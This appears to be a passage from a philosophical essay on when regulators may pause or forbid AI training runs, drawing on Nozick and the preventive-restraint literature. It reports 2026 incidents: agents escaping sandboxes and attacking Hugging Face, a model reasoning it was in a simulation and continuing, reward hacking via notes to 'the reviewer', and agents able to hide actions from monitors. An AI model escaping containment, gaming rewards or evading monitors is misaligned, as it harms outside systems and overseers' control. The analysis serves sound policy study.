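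The other answer is that the system's choice is a decision by someone else. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to build systems that pursue high-level goals through long plans at least as well as people do. They don't claim that these systems would be conscious, but compare them to corporations, which pursue goals and can own property and make contracts without being conscious. The comparison is limited because a corporation decides through people, whereas an AI system can take a step that no person has chosen.

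Incidents reported by Anthropic offer some support for treating AI systems as agents. Three models in similar situations behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. One recognized this in its reasoning and continued. Another first noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third stopped without being told to. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. It later named two likely failings, "motivated reasoning" and "recklessness". People use the same words for human faults, and the models did respond to signs in their surroundings, but so does a thermostat. Neither the words nor the behaviour proves that a system makes decisions in the sense Nozick had in mind.

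Suppose it does. The trainer still isn't in the stockpiler's position, because the decision to come isn't the trainer's. The trainer is more like the releaser, whose model is dangerous because of what others may do with it. Nozick's principle doesn't protect either of them. He also says that a person may have done everything needed to bring about a harm even if others still have to act, as when soldiers have yet to obey a commander's orders. In Anthropic's tests, the models had instructions to break into a fictional system, and the company had wrongly told them they were offline. They were a little like soldiers sent on an exercise with live ammunition. The agents at OpenAI had no instruction to attack Hugging Face, so Nozick's example fits them less well.

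A defender of AI developers could compare them to a couple who have a child. Parents also create someone who may do wrong, and a one-in-forty chance that the child will grow up to commit a terrible crime doesn't entitle anyone to forbid the birth. But parents have much less control over what their child becomes. Engineers choose the tasks and rewards that shape a system's behaviour, and OpenAI found that during one run its training had reinforced complex forms of cheating that may have contributed to the breach. A child also grows into an adult whom others can sue or punish. An AI system has no money to compensate its victims, so they would get nothing if the system's decision relieved the developer of responsibility.

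Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, because they think gains from trade would give people and AI systems a reason not to fight. They believe these rights would also make it possible to impose legal duties on the systems. A system that owned property could pay for some of the harm it did, and it would be more natural to treat its decisions as its own. The developer could still be fully responsible, since on Nozick's view one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

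Treating the system as an agent could also prevent the company from shutting it down, a result few defenders of AI companies would want. If the system has rights and its future wrongs depend on decisions it has not yet made, the further-decision principle seems to forbid shutting it down merely because it is likely to do harm. A defender can avoid this result by saying that a system may be able to decide and still have no rights, as Salib and Goldstein do when they separate the capacity to pursue goals from consciousness and personhood. But the defender then has to explain why a decision by something without rights should count in the developer's favor as the decision of another person.

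## Which grounds for early restraint reach a training run

A regulator who wants to stop a training run needs a reason that applies to that run and to the company behind it. The debate about restraining dangerous people offers several possible reasons, each depending on different facts about the developer. Some of those facts became known in 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments and two leading companies paused parts of their training.

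### An announced plan

If a developer's directors had resolved to use their next model to cripple another country's power stations, the developer would be like a country that has announced an attack. Others could justifiably stop it as early as when it buys the chips to train the model.

No leading AI company has announced a plan to do wrong. Some leaders of these companies have said that the technology could be extremely dangerous, and critics sometimes treat this as a confession. But going ahead anyway is a plan to take a risk, and it is a plan to do wrong only if nobody may impose that risk on other people. The critics still have to show that nobody may.

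A company's own promises can provide better evidence. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose its safety staff concluded that a run posed such a risk, and the directors agreed but ordered the run anyway. Breaking the promise might not cross anyone's boundary, but the directors would have decided to expose people to a danger they considered unacceptable. The minutes of their meeting would be about as strong evidence as the diary in McMahan's hospital case. A company that publishes no safety policy gives outsiders less to compare its conduct with, which is one reason to require safety plans, as New York does.

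### A process that needs nothing more from the developer

The super-device is a better model for most training runs, because the harm can follow without any further wrong decision and without the developer intending it. This ground for restraint can still apply when the developer is able to switch the system off, but the risk is smaller if staff reliably do so at the first sign of trouble.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tried to make stopping them more reliable. It describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after this monitoring brings up something concerning. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they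 can't. An agent might therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. This is a great improvement on July, when OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until six days after the attack had ended, but software can still do a lot in an hour.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

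OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

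This ground therefore applies to a run in which a capable system uses real tools in an environment with known weaknesses, if the risk of serious harm is high enough. It doesn't apply to a run that only trains a network to predict text in a sealed data centre, unless someone can explain how the run would cause harm outside it.

### Knowing or reckless steps

Ferzan would let the state restrain a person who has culpably started to carry out a plan to harm somebody. Her reasoning could extend to a developer that starts a training run it knows is seriously dangerous, with no adequate reason to impose the danger.

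Before July 2026 a developer might have said that it did not expect its agents to leave a test and attack another company, but no developer running similar tests could easily say so afterwards. Containment failed a second time in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, although the company had spent weeks tightening its security. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. A reckless developer would probably have carried on, so the September failure looks more like carelessness, or perhaps bad luck.

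A run can also show warning signs before anything escapes. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding too many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier saved version and changed the tasks. A company that saw the same signs and continued because going back was too expensive would be easier to accuse of recklessness.

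Proof that a developer was reckless would affect what the public owes it for stopping a run, since Nozick thinks people owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. But stopping a run should not require that proof. The well-meaning professor whose machine might destroy the world is not reckless if she sincerely believes it is safe, but her neighbours are in just as much danger as if she were.

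### Earlier violations

In Walen's view, a person who commits a serious enough crime can lose the presumption that he will obey the law. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. Few people would presume that a man who had broken into that many buildings would obey the law.

But OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face, and an accident doesn't show that the person responsible is willing to break the law. Past accidents are better treated as evidence of competence. A driver who has had five crashes may lose his licence even if nobody thinks he is a criminal, because the crashes show how he drives. A developer's incidents may similarly show how well it controls its systems, though they are weaker evidence once it has rebuilt its safeguards.

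This evidence also depends on which companies have looked for it. Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching more than 140,000 old test runs, and a rival may have a clean record only because it has never searched. If companies lost their freedom to train whenever they disclosed an incident, they would have a strong reason to stop searching.

### Quarantine

A training run, like an infection and unlike a dangerous man, may cause harm although nobody has decided to do wrong. An AI system is also easier to isolate than an infected person. Quarantine separates a person from his family and his job, but a developer can cut a system off from outside networks and often keep training it.

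Officials can justify quarantine only with evidence of infection or exposure. A training run might count as exposed if it uses the same software or training tasks as one that has gone wrong. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Any developer whose sandbox relied on the flawed version would have had good reason to update it before letting capable agents work there, even if its own agents had behaved well. A regulator could require that update without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

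Developers can test an AI system before ending its isolation, but a clean result is much less reassuring than a negative test for a well-understood virus.

### How well anyone can predict the danger

Developers keep changing their methods and scale, so training runs never form the long series of identical cases that Childs wanted, and each run is only a rough guide to the next. An estimate such as "2.5 percent" is therefore largely a judgment, though that doesn't rule out restraint.

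Developers mostly judge danger by testing a model they already have. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent tests, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

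On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had discovered two unknown flaws during one benchmark and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it had also broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer underneath. This is good evidence of what Astra can do, but a regulator deciding whether to let the training begin would not have had it.

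The rating also measures what a model can do, which is different from what it tends to do. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of the tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the results may not carry over to other settings. If they do, Astra is both more capable and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

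It is also hard to rule out rare failures by testing. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in every 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. Suppose a new model breaks out at exactly that rate, and the company gives it 1,000 independent tests. The chance that all 1,000 will be clean is

(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

So the model would pass 96 times out of 100, and could still break out several times once the company used it widely. Testers can improve their chances by designing tests to elicit misbehaviour, but they have to think of the right situations. Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us" about misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

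Outside measurement has limits too. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models had already reached that level.

### What a compute threshold can stand in for

Inspectors can use a compute threshold to decide where to look first, because the largest runs are the most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before.

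An inspector cannot tell from a run's size whether the system has access to the internet, whether its sandbox leaks, whether its tasks reward cheating or what the directors intend to do with it. Those facts largely determine whether a run falls under any of the grounds discussed so far. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August while it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. The company doesn't say the smaller runs were more dangerous, and it may have needed them less. But a rule based only on size would have stopped the large run and let the small ones continue.

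Suppose 20 runs a year exceed a threshold and one of them would do serious harm. A ban would stop 19 harmless runs to prevent the dangerous one. If the threshold instead led to an inspection, and inspectors were as accurate as the screening tool in the example of the town, they would stop about two of the 19 harmless runs and have a one-in-five chance of missing the dangerous one. That chance might be acceptable if the danger were a stolen database, but not if it were an epidemic. Nobody knows how accurate inspections of AI runs would be, and they could easily be less accurate than the town's tool.

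### What the pauses showed

While its largest run was on hold in August, OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved. Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for its unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training but was keeping some tasks on hold until someone had reviewed them or an improved monitor was ready.

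OpenAI's September pause has also ended. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. The Tribune quotes it as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September, several days earlier than the Los Angeles Times had suggested. Outsiders had to rely on the company for both dates.

If a company can pause a training run and resume it later without losing much, a regulator has less reason to forbid the run at the start. The regulator can wait for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters that testers can examine. Suppose inspectors pause a 100-day run for a week at the halfway point to test the system. The developer loses a week, whereas a ban would have prevented the whole run, and the inspectors know far more about the system than anyone did on the first day.

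Waiting is safe only if the system can't do serious damage between checks. Anthropic could throw away three days of training and start again from an earlier checkpoint, but restoring a checkpoint could not undo what OpenAI's agents had already done to Hugging Face. So the case for waiting is strong while a run is well isolated, but it becomes weak once the system can reach outside computers.

The developers also controlled the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily" told the administration of its plan to delay the model. The company decided how serious the danger was, which work to stop and when its repairs were good enough. It may have judged this well, but a company whose rivals are catching up has a reason to restart too soon. Anthropic itself called for a "lawful, verifiable,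 effective mechanism" through which the industry could coordinate its pace.

Two companies stopped voluntarily for a few weeks after incidents that had embarrassed them, and a defender of the companies can cite this in their favor. It is some evidence of how those two would behave again, but weak evidence of how other developers would behave, or how any developer would handle a danger that would take two years to fix. If an official could order a stop only when a developer refused to make a necessary one, careful companies would lose very little.

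Governments can already act quickly against released models. Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic disabled two models on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls on national security grounds. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The controls limited who could use finished models but would not have stopped Anthropic from training a new one.

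### When waiting would give up the power to act

If regulators wait for better evidence, they may be unable to act on it when they get it. By then, the system may have escaped and copied itself to computers nobody controls, the company may have published the system's parameters, or the company may have become so powerful that no government can make it stop.

The escape needs no further wrong decision by the developer, so if it is likely enough, Nozick's principle allows others to forbid the run without relying on the argument about losing power. Publication does require a decision, so others could normally wait and stop it then, unless the company acted too fast. Nozick raises a similar problem, but doesn't resolve it, when he asks what X may do if Y plans to use the device next week but could use it tomorrow.

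The powerful company is the closest parallel to Y, the country that is arming. Nozick's reply, that it is not absurd to expect X to hold back, depends on Y's early steps being harmless in themselves, "supposing certain continuations". When X's loss of power is temporary, X can still hope to recover if Y continues badly, by finding allies, building better weapons or waiting for Y to decline. If the loss is permanent, X has to rely on the good conduct of Y's present leaders and all their successors.

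A permanent loss doesn't show that the developer has wronged anyone. A company that trains a useful system for good reasons is as innocent the day before it becomes unstoppable as it was a year earlier. So Nozick's reply still holds as a judgment about the company, but it is much less convincing as a complete guide to what everyone else may do. His principle depends on people still being able to respond once someone decides to do wrong. Here they would have to accept not only a weaker position but the loss of all ability to enforce their rights against the company.

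They should first try to keep that ability without using force. Governments can buy their own chips, improve their defences and refuse to give the company contracts, just as X may arm itself or look for allies. If that isn't enough, they could require the company to preserve some means of stopping the system. This is milder than a ban, but if its purpose is to guard against the company's own later wrongs, it is still preventive restraint, which a strict reading of Nozick forbids. That reading is too demanding here. If there is good evidence that the loss is near and irreversible, a requirement that keeps the public able to respond seems permissible, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The officials who enforce it could also become impossible to resist, so courts or other governments would need the power to overrule them.

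### Catastrophic moral horror

In a footnote, Nozick leaves open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and he asks what a theory with that exception would look like. A supporter of a training ban needs to answer the second question too, because whether the exception would justify a ban depends almost entirely on how likely the horror has to be.

The exception will never apply to a training run if the disaster has to be certain, and it will apply to far too much if any chance is enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which someone might call a horror. But a theorist who triggers the exception by multiplying the harm by its probability has returned to the rule *p* × *H* ≥ *v* and all its problems. The exception makes more sense if it requires a serious chance, supported by evidence, of a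 disaster far beyond ordinary crimes and accidents. The restraint must also be likely to prevent the disaster, and a ban in one country might only move the run to another.

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously and fund research into it. But the question covered everything anyone might build before 2100, and a regulator needs to know about the run planned for next week. For Astra, the best public evidence showed a dangerous ability to attack computers, but also good behavior in tests. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Even someone who distrusts that conclusion would find it hard to show that stopping the run was the only way to avoid a horror.

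A future run could meet the standard if, for instance, tests showed that a system repeatedly tried to copy itself to outside computers and that no available sandbox could contain it. The process ground would already allow a ban in that case. The catastrophe exception would add something only where the danger depended on the developer's own later choices, as with the company that stockpiles chips. People who used the exception there would override the rights of someone who had made no wrong decision. As in McMahan's case of the five-year-old boy, they would still owe that person something. Nozick's usual rule, which leaves out lost profits, might then provide too little compensation.

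### Conditions that the grounds share

Apart from the catastrophe exception, these grounds all require evidence about the particular run or the people conducting it, such as a written plan, a leaking sandbox, an ignored warning or a component that has already failed elsewhere. A high general estimate of the danger from AI can justify looking for such evidence, but it isn't evidence of this kind. Exceeding a compute threshold can also justify looking, provided the company is obliged to accept the inspection.

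Whoever restrains a run should also use the least restrictive means that will work. If the danger is that agents may reach the internet, officials should order the company to cut the connection before ordering it to stop training. OpenAI did roughly this after July, when it reviewed its suspended work item by item and resumed whatever met its new security rules. A complete stop makes sense when nobody yet knows how the system got out, or when the company can't show that a milder measure works.

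An order to stop should have a time limit. The pauses of 2026 lasted from 11 days to several weeks, which suggests that a first order of about a month would often be enough to find and fix a fault. Officials could ask for another month if the fault persisted, but they would have to produce new evidence or show that the old danger remained. Otherwise a temporary order could become a permanent cap without anyone arguing for one.

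The developer should get a hearing, though not always before an order takes effect. If AI agents are attacking a hospital's computers, an official should be able to stop them at once and explain the order to a judge within days. The explanation matters because a company that doesn't know what an order is meant to prevent can't show that the danger is absent, and may not know what to repair. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the June export controls without ever explaining them.

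A hearing would also help the regulator, because the developer has the logs and test results and often knows more about the run than anyone else. The developer might refuse to hand them over to protect trade secrets, but a judge could examine them in private. If the developer still refused, the judge could reasonably keep the order in force for now. Leroy Peterson's denials also counted against him, but he had no records that could have settled the question, whereas the developer would be choosing to withhold its records.
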